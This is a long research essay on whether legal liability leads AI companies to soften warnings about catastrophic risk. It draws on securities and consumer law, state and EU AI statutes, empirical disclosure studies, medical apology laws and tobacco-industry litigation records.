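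Congress added the statutory safe harbour in 1995. Under U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is not liable to private plaintiffs for a written forecast if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. It is also not liable if the plaintiff can't prove that the responsible executive actually knew the forecast was false. For a spoken forecast, an executive can meet the first condition by giving a short caution and pointing listeners to a written document that contains the details, so the risk warnings in a 10-K can help protect an optimistic forecast on an earnings call.

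The safe harbour covers statements of management's plans and objectives as well as revenue forecasts, so it could cover a statement such as "we intend to pause training if our tests show a dangerous capability". But it applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case, and it excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is for an initial public offering, so the company can't use the safe harbour for statements made in connection with that offering.

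That exclusion mostly discourages optimism, not warnings about danger. Rose argues in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that it keeps companies from publicly sharing management's projections when they first sell shares. These companies can still rely on the bespeaks caution doctrine and on a weaker SEC rule that protects forecasts made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Since the statute won't protect their forecasts, the warnings in their S-1s become more valuable.

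Wording a statement as an opinion gives a company some further protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had said it believed its contracts were lawful, and the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis, such as its own lawyers' advice to the contrary. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is fairly safe if the company tested the safeguards and they worked, but much less safe if its own safety researchers had reported that they failed.

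*2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a suit that accused GitLab, a software company, of overstating its AI tools. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in August 2025, partly because GitLab had used phrases such as "we believe" and "we think". In a case against Tesla that December, the Ninth Circuit found that the company's warnings about "highly complex" technology weakened any inference of fraud from its missed self-driving deadlines. Both companies were defending optimistic claims, but companies can hedge warnings in the same way. A lawyer who worries about "we will lose control of our models" can change it to "we believe we could lose control of our models" and still disclose the danger.

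The lawsuits so far also suggest that companies face more legal risk from boasting about AI than from warning about it. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire—and the regulatory reckoning is coming*, cites data from the consulting firm Secretariat on 51 AI-related securities class actions filed over five years. A significant majority alleged that companies had overstated or misrepresented what their AI could do. An investor could in principle sue over an exaggerated warning if it scared them into selling, or if a line like "our model could take over the internet" made the technology sound valuable and led them to buy. But the investor would have to show that the company didn't believe the warning, which would be difficult when its executives have repeated it for years.

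### Statements to consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the long-standing policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company that told parents its chatbot was safe for children could break the law even if its executives believed the claim.

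Consumers can't sue under Section 5, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, the FTC normally obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company later violates it. State consumer laws often let individuals sue, but plaintiffs generally have to show some loss.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered companies that offer companion chatbots to explain, among other things, what they had told users and parents about negative effects (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). In 2026 it opened a wider investigation that reached Anthropic and OpenAI.

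A consultation submission is unlikely to draw a lawsuit, since it addresses officials and doesn't sell anything. Companies can't be completely sure of that in California, where the state's highest court ruled in 2002 that Nike could face a false-advertising suit over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. Some of Nike's statements had appeared in letters to newspapers and university officials. But the suit accused Nike of making conditions sound better than they were, so this precedent too creates more legal risk for reassurances than for warnings.

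### When two documents disagree

Suppose an AI company tells a government agency, "Our safeguards keep the risk of losing control within acceptable limits," but warns in its S-1, filed the same year, that its safeguards may not prevent it from losing control of its models.

Buyers who lose money will struggle to win a lawsuit. Their Section 11 claim fails because the company gave the warning in the S-1. A Rule 10b-5 claim over the submission to the agency is also weak, because the company had told investors the truth in the S-1. Federal prosecutors could ask whether the company knowingly lied to the agency, but they would struggle to prove that a phrase as vague as "acceptable limits" was false.

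The reverse, a submission that describes grave risks alongside an S-1 that describes mild ones, is much worse for the company, because a buyer can use the submission to argue that the S-1 omitted something material. Under Section 11, the buyer wouldn't have to prove intent to deceive. Under Rule 10b-5, the submission would help prove what the company knew. The company could reasonably argue that the omission wasn't material because anyone could have read the submission. But to use the buyer's knowledge as a defense under Section 11, it would have to prove that this buyer actually knew of the omission.

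Employees can create a similar mismatch. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. According to State of AI, he also said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The article argued that a frank S-1 would give plaintiffs a damaging concession, while a mild one would be publicly contradicted by a current employee, which might be worse. Hubinger's estimate is a personal opinion and doesn't prove that an S-1 is false, but investors could cite it if the company said it believed it had the problem under control. The S-1 that Anthropic filed mentions existential risk only briefly, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

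Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at the law firm Cooley, call the wider problem "dual misrepresentation risk". New AI laws require companies to write safety reports, incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs can compare these documents with what the company told investors and customers, so one mismatch can lead to liability under both an AI statute and securities or consumer law. Connecticut's new law, for example, requires large AI developers to give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe later caused the share price to fall, an investor could use those summaries to argue that executives knew their public statements were false.

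The partners' main precedent is a suit against General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car unit. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It had legal duties to tell regulators what had happened, and the full account became public only after California suspended its permit. In March 2025 a federal judge compared the regulatory record with Cruise's milder public statements and found the gaps wide enough for investors to plead both falsity and scienter.

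The judge also let investors challenge the claim that Cruise's cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a technical definition, but rejected their challenge to the phrase "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues conclude that companies should generally use plain, nontechnical language in public. They also recommend putting every statement about AI through a shared review, using the same terms in all documents, and checking for words such as "all" and "fully" that make a vague claim testable. Cooley sells this kind of advice, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names it among the firms working on OpenAI's listing.

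The advice is some of the best evidence of what lawyers want AI companies to do, and it doesn't fit the liability explanation very well. The partners never tell companies to play down danger in what they send to governments. They want companies to be consistent and make fewer testable claims. A company that followed the advice might write "advanced AI poses serious risks" in a submission and leave out the failure rate of its latest model. Pao, Waxman and Piroli expect companies to move towards "broader, less precise descriptions" like this, and call it unfortunate. Legal review could easily make submissions vaguer, but it doesn't explain well why a submission would avoid the subject of catastrophe altogether.

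### Talking before a share sale

US law restricts what a company can say around a share sale. The company can't offer shares before it files a registration statement, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* notes. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". The ban covers speech as well as writing, and publicity that builds interest in the shares counts as an offer, according to *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post on the personal-finance blog Financial Samurai. The restrictions loosen once the company files publicly. If the company breaks the rules, buyers may be able to demand their money back.

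The effect shows in Anthropic's (2026) announcement on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Anthropic named the SEC rule that permitted the announcement, gave no price or number of shares, and stressed that the announcement wasn't an offer. Yet securities law didn't stop Amodei from talking about AI's dangers before the public filing. In September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and told a television interviewer that the industry had lied about AI's risks.

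Gun-jumping rules mainly target hype before a share sale, and a warning about agents taking over the internet is unlikely to promote the shares. Companies also usually remedy a possible violation by adding the interview to the filing. Google did this in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before its share sale.

The rules on what companies can say around a share offering may soon loosen. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 he would welcome reform of restrictions that regulators had not updated in more than 20 years. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to protect more ordinary business communications around an offering. If executives spoke more freely after such a change, that would suggest the old rules had restrained them. Consultation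 submissions address officials and are usually unrelated to a share sale, so the rules are unlikely to have affected them much.

### Laws that require a written account of risk

Until recently, no US law required an AI company to put its views on catastrophic risk in writing unless it was selling securities. California changed that with SB 53, its frontier AI act, and New York and the European Union have passed laws with similar aims.

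| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| Main documents | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries for the state of catastrophic risk from internal use | A published framework and model reports, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for the state | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
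| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Varies with the severity of the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 forbids the AI developers it covers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The act defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

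The ban doesn't mention any particular type of document, so it appears to cover consultation submissions and interviews as well as the reports the act requires. A company might challenge such a broad reading on free-speech grounds. Only California's attorney general can enforce the ban, and it exempts statements "made in good faith" that were reasonable in the circumstances.

That exemption should protect a company that sincerely overestimates a danger. The ban targets companies that tell officials their models pose no serious risk when their own tests suggest otherwise. The penalty is tiny for a firm with billions in revenue, but an official finding that it had misled the public would be very useful to investors' lawyers.

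New York's RAISE Act borrows much from California's law. According to Pao and colleagues, it requires companies to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and explicitly bars materially false or misleading statements in what they report to regulators.

In the EU, the AI Act imposes the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet them. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter assess four named risks, including loss of control, and describe their findings to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office promised to treat signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith, but only for the first year, which ended in August 2026. The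 Commission can now fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a formal request. "Incomplete" covers omissions that Rule 10b-5 would allow.

All three systems keep some of these documents from the public. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public-records law, and lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions. Under the EU code, companies need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to manage the risks. This confidentiality isn't legal privilege, so an injured person might still obtain a report through discovery. If a company is franker in these reports than in its consultation submissions, that may be because there are penalties for misleading regulators,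 or simply because it was asked directly about catastrophe.

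## Experiments and statistical studies of whether legal exposure reduces disclosure

US law gives companies some reasons to put dangers in writing and other reasons to leave them out, so the rules alone don't show which they tend to do. Researchers in economics, accounting and medicine have tested whether people say less when their words could be used in court, though hardly any of this work concerns AI or letters to governments.

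### When ignorance is cheaper than knowledge

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled a firm that doesn't know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm discloses the result only if it is reassuring. Buyers expect this, but when a firm says nothing, they can't tell whether it found an alarming result or never investigated.

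Suppose half of all products cause $2 of expected harm per unit, the other half cause $10, and half of the firms have tested theirs. Firms with good results announce them. The silent firms are then the untested ones, whose products cause $6 of harm on average, and the tested ones with bad results. Buyers who work this out expect $7.33 of harm from a silent firm. A firm that knows its product causes $10 of harm therefore gains by staying silent.

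Firms that must disclose whatever they learn can't withhold a bad result, so they test less than they would if disclosure were voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure reveals more of what firms already know but gives them less reason to find out more.

Adding ordinary negligence liability changes little in the model, because firms take the care the law requires and so owe nothing. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, buyers don't need the information because they know they will be compensated.

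The model leaves out the feature that matters most for admissions, which is that damages can rise because a company knew about a danger. Adding it takes a little arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a product has a serious defect, L the ordinary damages if it does, M the extra damages (mostly punitive) if the company knew and did nothing, and F the cost of a fix. A company that doesn't test expects to pay p × L. A company that tests will either fix a defect or pay the full damages, whichever is cheaper, so it expects to pay

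cost of the test + p × min(F, L + M).

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of a defect that would lead to $20 million in ordinary damages, plus $80 million more if the company knew about it and didn't fix it. If the fix costs $5 million, the company's expected cost is $2 million without testing and $500,000 plus the price of the test with it, so testing is worth up to $1.5 million. If the fix costs $50 million, the expected cost with testing rises to $5 million, and the company is better off not testing even if the test is free. Without the extra damages, a free test would do the company no harm, because it could leave the defect unfixed and pay the $20 million. Liability that depends on knowledge therefore discourages testing when the fix costs more than the ordinary damages. Courts reduce this problem by also holding companies responsible for dangers they should have known about.

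Loss of control over AI looks like one of these expensive dangers, because nobody has a cheap fix. But the leading AI companies can't claim not to know about it when their chief executives discuss it on television. An official who reads an OpenAI submission that omits loss of control won't conclude that OpenAI has never looked into it. The incentive could well stop a company from running or recording a test of a particular model, but it doesn't explain well why a company would omit a danger that everyone knows it has considered.

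### Do jurors punish a company for analysing a risk?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a drunk driver rear-ended a Chevrolet Malibu and six people were severely burned. The plaintiffs had a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer valued a life at $200,000 and put the cost of deaths from fuel fires at about $2.40 per car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The trial judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

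In *Corporate risk analysis*, an article published the following year, Viscusi asked whether jurors in such cases punish the decision or the analysis behind it. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a story about a carmaker that had not improved an electrical system. The improvement would have cost $400 a vehicle, or $40 million in all, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had changed its later designs. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had reached its decision.

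Viscusi (2002) added two versions in a follow-up with 206 people. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) brings the results together.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it believed any risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
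| An analysis that valued each life at $3 million, the safety regulator's own figure | No fewer | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company never used (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had made other parts safer (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The analysis barely changed how many people wanted to punish the company, but greatly increased how much they wanted it to pay. They wanted the company that followed the regulator's method to pay the most. Viscusi suspects that jurors took the company's value of a life as a starting point and went above it to send a message.

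This is the best experimental support for the first mechanism, in which a company fears that its own words will be used as evidence against it, but it has limits. The participants read a short summary, heard no opposing lawyers and didn't deliberate. Judges also review large awards, and Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* considered the result unsurprising after the Ford Pinto scandal, in which Ford had declined to make the car safer for $11 per vehicle based on a similar calculation.

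The experiment also tested how mock jurors react to a cost-benefit decision, not to a warning. The company in it put a monetary value on lives and then decided the fix wasn't worth it. A company that tells a government that AI agents may escape control does neither. The nearest equivalent would be an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more and says the benefits justify going ahead. AI executives have come close to saying this in public.

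Some companies seem to have learned to be careful about how they describe risks. After GM delayed recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, a 2014 settlement with its regulator made public a memo that warned staff against "judgment words" such as "defect", "safety", "serious", "catastrophic" and "apocalyptic". GM officials had classed the switch, which the company linked to 13 deaths, as a matter of customer "convenience". Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits probably shaped this culture, though he accepts that nobody has established the causal link.

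The memo covered internal reports, which plaintiffs can get through discovery. Vocabulary is much easier to control in a policy submission, which is short enough for lawyers to read every word before it goes out. If GM's lawyers worried about "serious" in an engineering report, an AI company's lawyers could easily worry about "catastrophic" in a letter to the White House. But GM's caution did little to protect it. In 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, and its 2014 recalls, which also covered other defects, cost $4.1 billion.

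### What companies do after investors sue them

Experiments with mock jurors show what a company might fear from a jury. Accounting researchers have studied how companies respond to legal risk mostly by looking at earnings forecasts, because these are voluntary, dated and easy to count.

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed companies through 827 investor class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After the suits, the companies were less likely to hold conference calls about earnings or to issue forecasts. The forecasts they did issue were shorter-term, contained fewer numbers and gave wider ranges. Their accuracy didn't change, so the companies had not become worse at forecasting. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that litigation leads companies to avoid statements they could later be held accountable for.

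In *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, Lowry (2009) accepted that the decline in disclosure was real, which appears to fit the liability explanation, but questioned how to interpret it. Good and bad news expose a company to different legal risks, and counting all forecasts together can hide a change in the mix of the two.

Billings et al. (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs*, read the complaints in 654 suits over earnings disclosure filed from 2001 to 2015 and compared the companies' disclosures in the two years before each suit with those in the two years after. Forecasts that lowered investors' expectations rose 28%, from about 0.50 to 0.64 per quarter, while forecasts that raised expectations fell by about a fifth, from 0.45 to 0.36. Managers also issued warnings earlier and good news later. Press releases with negative news rose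 from 1.35 to 2.31 per quarter.

The sued companies earned less after the suits, so some of the extra warnings may reflect extra bad news. Billings et al. tried to account for this by controlling for performance and comparing the companies with similar ones that had not been sued, and the pattern remained. In 43% of the suits, investors alleged that managers had given no warning, and in the rest they alleged that the warnings had been inadequate. This suggests why the pattern exists, since managers who had defended such suits would have little reason to blame warnings for them.

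### What happens when the law changes

Companies that investors sue are unusual, and their past disclosures may have helped cause the suits. Researchers avoid this problem by using court rulings or statutes that change the legal risk for many companies at once.

In 1999 a Ninth Circuit ruling made investor suits harder to bring by requiring plaintiffs to set out facts strongly suggesting deliberate recklessness, while other circuits accepted ordinary recklessness. Class actions fell 50% more there than in the rest of the country. *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (American Accounting Association, 2019) describes a study by Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei, who compared 467 companies in the circuit's nine states with 467 similar companies elsewhere over the four years before and after the ruling. The two groups issued forecasts about equally often before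 the ruling. Afterwards, the Ninth Circuit companies were about 6% less likely to issue any forecast in a year, and by the third year they averaged 2.5 forecasts, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

Houston and his co-authors found that companies in the Ninth Circuit issued fewer forecasts after their legal risk fell, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits kept them quiet. These companies started forecasting more again after the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007, which undid much of the legal protection they had gained. This reversal is fairly convincing evidence that the law caused the change, since another cause would have had to switch direction at the same time. Companies in Nevada also forecast less after a 2001 state law lowered their legal risk.

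Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, found the opposite for a different kind of lawsuit, the derivative suit, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws that required shareholders to ask the board's permission before filing one. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members are defendants. After these laws passed, companies issued more earnings forecasts and more voluntary reports of important events, and they wrote longer discussions of their business in their annual reports. Disclosures of good and bad news increased by similar amounts. The effect was concentrated among companies that had faced a higher risk of derivative suits and those in less predictable businesses, where an honest forecast can easily turn out wrong.

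This is the best evidence from listed companies that legal risk suppresses disclosure, including disclosure of bad news, but it may wrongly assume that the state laws reduced derivative suits. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *The need to validate exogenous shocks* and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on suits between 1996 and 2015, whereas an earlier study had estimated a drop of a third. They also found no evidence of a change in voluntary disclosure. If they are right, something other than legal risk must explain the extra disclosure that Bourveau and colleagues measured.

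Researchers still disagree about whether the laws reduced litigation risk. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, assume they did, and found that insiders traded more profitably after the laws passed, especially when selling. That suggests managers noticed the laws even if the number of suits barely changed. Still, it would be unwise to rest much of the liability explanation on them.

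Earnings forecasts are only loosely similar to warnings about AI. Nelson and Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) examines a closer match, written descriptions of risk. The SEC made risk factors mandatory in annual reports from December 2005. Before that, companies could choose whether to include them, and the safe harbour for forecasts gave them an incentive to do so. In the voluntary period, companies with a higher risk of lawsuits listed more risk factors, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Companies with a lower risk of lawsuits caught up after the requirement took effect.

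A 2007 paper by the same two researchers found, according to Billings et al., that companies add cautionary language when their litigation risk rises but don't remove it when the risk falls. Deleting an old warning can look suspicious, and keeping it has no downside. A long list of risk factors may therefore reflect a company's past concerns more than its current ones.

### Why the results point in different directions

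Separating good news from warnings resolves much, but not all, of the disagreement. The table shows the results for each. Those for the two court rulings come from Billings et al.'s summary of earlier work.

| Change in legal exposure | Good-news forecasts | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Investors sue the company | Fewer and later | More and earlier |
| A 1999 ruling makes suits harder in western states | No change detected | Fewer |
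| A 2010 Supreme Court ruling bars US suits over shares bought on foreign exchanges | Fewer | Fewer |
| State laws make derivative suits harder (effect on suits disputed) | More | More |

In the first three rows, warnings rise and fall with legal exposure. An early warning lowers the share price somewhat before investors have much to sue over. An optimistic forecast does the reverse, because it raises the price and puts a promise in writing.

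Jonathan Rogers, Andrew Van Buskirk and Sarah Zechman found that companies sued by investors had used more optimistic language than companies that were not sued, according to The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012). They suggested that managing tone could be "a straightforward means of reducing litigation risk".

Some evidence supports the other side. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Disclosure* (2015) describes research on companies already facing fraud class actions. Those that had said more in press releases and conference calls tended to do worse. Saying more gives plaintiffs more to quote, but this is a correlation, and a company in deep trouble may also have more to explain. The same researchers accept that disclosing bad news early can lower the risk and cost of a suit.

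In injury suits, by contrast, a written record can increase what a company pays, as it did for Viscusi's carmaker. So whether legal exposure reduces or increases disclosure depends on who might sue as well as on what the company says.

### Doctors and protected apologies

The studies of investor suits examine what happens when the odds of a lawsuit change. Research in medicine comes closer to testing whether people disclose less because their statements could be used against them in court, since many states have stopped plaintiffs from using certain statements as evidence.

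Lawyers long told doctors never to apologise, because a jury might treat "I'm sorry" as an admission of fault. By the late 2010s, 39 states had passed laws that keep some apologies out of malpractice trials. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, but a minority also protect admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that doctors would speak more openly and patients who heard an apology would be less likely to sue.

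McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested the second hope in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of claims from an insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. For doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, apology laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. This is probably because an apology can alert a patient to an error they would otherwise have missed. The patient's lawyer can't quote the apology in court, but can order the medical records and hire an expert. Surgeons saw no substantial change, probably because patients usually already know when an operation has been botched.

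By contrast, Ho and Liu found in *Does Sorry Work?* (2011) that apology laws sped up settlements and reduced payments, most of all in cases with severe injuries. The findings probably differ partly because public records mostly show claims that ended in a payment, while the insurer's files also included claims that did not.

Both studies measure lawsuits, so neither shows whether doctors became more candid. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) came closer to measuring candor by surveying about 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada about disclosing errors. Canadian doctors face a much milder malpractice system, yet the two groups had similar attitudes and experiences. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. Survey answers can differ from what doctors do in practice, but these results count against the view that legal fear is the main thing keeping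 professionals quiet.

The University of Michigan's hospitals went further than any apology law. In 2001 they began to investigate errors, admit them to patients and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. When they judged the care reasonable, they explained why and defended it in court. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that after the change, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Total liability costs dropped by more than half.

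The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. A 2018 study of similar programmes in Massachusetts, by Kachalia and a different team, used comparison hospitals and found smaller benefits. The trend in new claims improved at some of the hospitals, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. The last finding matters most here because lawyers had predicted that candour would lead to many more lawsuits.

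The Michigan results are weak evidence that candour is safe for AI companies. The hospitals told a particular patient about a particular injury and offered money at the same time, whereas an AI company that warns a government about future models has no injured person to apologise to or compensate. The apology laws may be a better comparison. Their effects suggest that shielding a statement from juries does little to protect a defendant if the statement leads people to other evidence. A frank submission from an AI company could lead people to such evidence if it disclosed an incident or a test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

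### From earnings forecasts to policy submissions

Legal exposure probably affects optimistic statements and warnings differently at AI companies too. If fear of investor suits shaped their submissions, the companies would cut confident statements first and keep general warnings. Softening the warnings is the opposite pattern, so these studies count against fear of investor suits as an explanation.

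The loss of precision should also carry over, and it matches the vaguer wording that Pao, Waxman and Piroli expect from companies. Fear of liability explains vagueness better than it explains other kinds of softening.

The pressure to warn applies less to consultation submissions, because a company has no general duty to make them complete. The threat of injury suits also gives it only a weak reason to leave out a general warning about catastrophe. The legal incentives to include or omit such a warning are therefore both small, and even a modest political reason could outweigh them.

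Earnings forecasts also differ from warnings about AI in how soon they can be proved wrong. Investors learn within months whether a forecast was right, and a class action can follow the same week. A warning that AI could escape human control by 2030 can't be proved wrong that quickly, and the company faces little liability if it never comes true. The forecasting studies also cover listed companies, so they apply better to Google and Meta than to OpenAI and Anthropic.

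Billings et al.'s method would suit this question. A researcher could compare an AI company's submissions from the two years before its first serious injury suit with those from the two years after, counting general warnings, reassurances and specific facts about the company's own models separately. If lawyers caused the changes, specific facts and reassurances should become rarer while general warnings stay about as common. A drop in general warnings alone would suggest another cause.

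## Case histories from tobacco, oil and internet companies

A company's internal documents sometimes show why somebody cut a particular sentence, which statistical studies of how much companies disclose can't do. Lawsuits and leaks have made such documents public in a few industries.

Lawyers can limit a company's internal records by telling researchers not to run a study, or not to record or keep its results. They can also remove mention of a danger from the company's public filings to a government. People tend to call both a cover-up, but softening refers only to the change in filings.

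A lawyer who fears injury suits has more reason to worry about internal records than about letters to an agency. Internal records often name a particular product and defect, while the letters are mostly general and often public from the start. So proof that lawyers edited laboratory reports is only weak evidence that they also edited letters to agencies.

### Tobacco lawyers and internal research

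Cigarette makers worried about injury suits for decades, and their lawyers wrote about it. Around 1980 Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, asked whether admitting "that smoking is harmful to heavy smokers" would also mean admitting that the company had "killed a lot of people each year for a very long time". He expected such an admission to bring catastrophic civil damages, government regulation and perhaps criminal charges. Taylor, in *Legal Affairs*, quotes this memo and a 1970 letter in which David Hardy, an outside lawyer, warned the company that staff remarks accepting that cigarettes cause disease could be "fatal to the defense". Both men feared that admissions would hurt the company in court, as the liability explanation predicts, though Pepples also feared regulation.

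This fear affected which research the companies did and published. In 1983 a lawyer at Hardy's firm advised Philip Morris that doing and publishing nicotine research "clearly seems ill-advised from a litigation point of view". Soon afterwards, according to Taylor, the company ordered two researchers to suppress a study in which rats gave up food and water to get nicotine. It then closed their laboratory and fired them.

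Kendrick Wells, another Brown & Williamson lawyer, wanted lawyers involved in all smoking and health work at the company's parent, British American Tobacco (BAT), "from conception through every step". In 1986 he flagged a project on how smoke particles stay in the airways, because the data "could be used by the plaintiff". Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1*, which reproduces both memos, adds that the lawyers asked not to be told about research they judged too sensitive. Hanauer, Bero and colleagues found that the company's lawyers controlled the language its scientists used, tried to make research documents legally privileged and removed "deadwood" from the files (*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits*, 1995).

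BAT also had a "mental copy rule": employees were to assume that anything they wrote would end up on the front page of the local newspaper. David Schechter, a former general counsel of BAT's American subsidiary, testified in 2002 that the rule and the company's document retention programme were meant to keep papers away from plaintiffs, the public and the press. He also gave ordinary business reasons for the programme. A judge in Australia had found that year that BAT's Australian subsidiary destroyed thousands of documents to defeat lawsuits, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in December.

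Tobacco companies also had reasons other than lawsuits to avoid research. Gehan's *Report of Special Master* reviewed the evidence for a Minnesota court deciding which industry documents were privileged. In 1974 Lorillard's research director told his chief executive that the industry had chosen its joint research programmes for purposes such as "public relations, political relations, position for litigation". In 1980 a Philip Morris research executive sent the Lorillard director a list headed "Subjects To Be Avoided", which included attempts to relate human disease to smoking. The plaintiffs selected these papers, and Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted* reports that a defence lawyer at the later trial complained about documents taken out of context.

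### What tobacco companies told the government

Tobacco companies also misled officials. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major cigarette makers had committed civil racketeering. She found that they had known many of the facts about smoking for 50 years or more and had denied them "to the public, to the Government, and to the public health community". She also found that lawyers had played an "absolutely central role". They told scientists what research to do and vetted scientific papers and public relations materials, according to the passages Mooney quotes in *Seven Days to Go*. An appeals court upheld her findings in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

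In finding 4034, which the blog post *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces, Kessler wrote that the tobacco companies suppressed research, destroyed documents and misused legal privilege both to protect themselves in smoking lawsuits and to avoid regulation. She didn't say which motive mattered more. William Farone, a former Philip Morris executive, also linked the two when he testified that the company ran studies in Germany whose results "were not to be available to lawsuits or the U.S. government", according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris 'Secretly' Conducted Studies on Effects of Cigarette Smoking, Witness Testifies*.

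The dates also suggest that lawsuits were not the only reason tobacco companies played down the risk. The companies published their "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which disputed the link with lung cancer, in January 1954. Gehan dates the first smoking and health suit involving more than one of the big manufacturers to that March. The companies may have expected the suits, but they also had a commercial reason to reassure frightened customers.

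On 14 April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Six said they believed nicotine was not addictive. The seventh, Jim Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, said that cigarettes didn't meet "the classic definitions of addiction". Taylor thinks lawyers had coached them, since a sincere-sounding belief and a narrow definition would protect them from a perjury charge. His inference is reasonable, but he quotes no memo to prove it. The executives also had a regulatory motive, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering whether to regulate nicotine as a drug, and an admission that it was addictive would have helped the agency's case.

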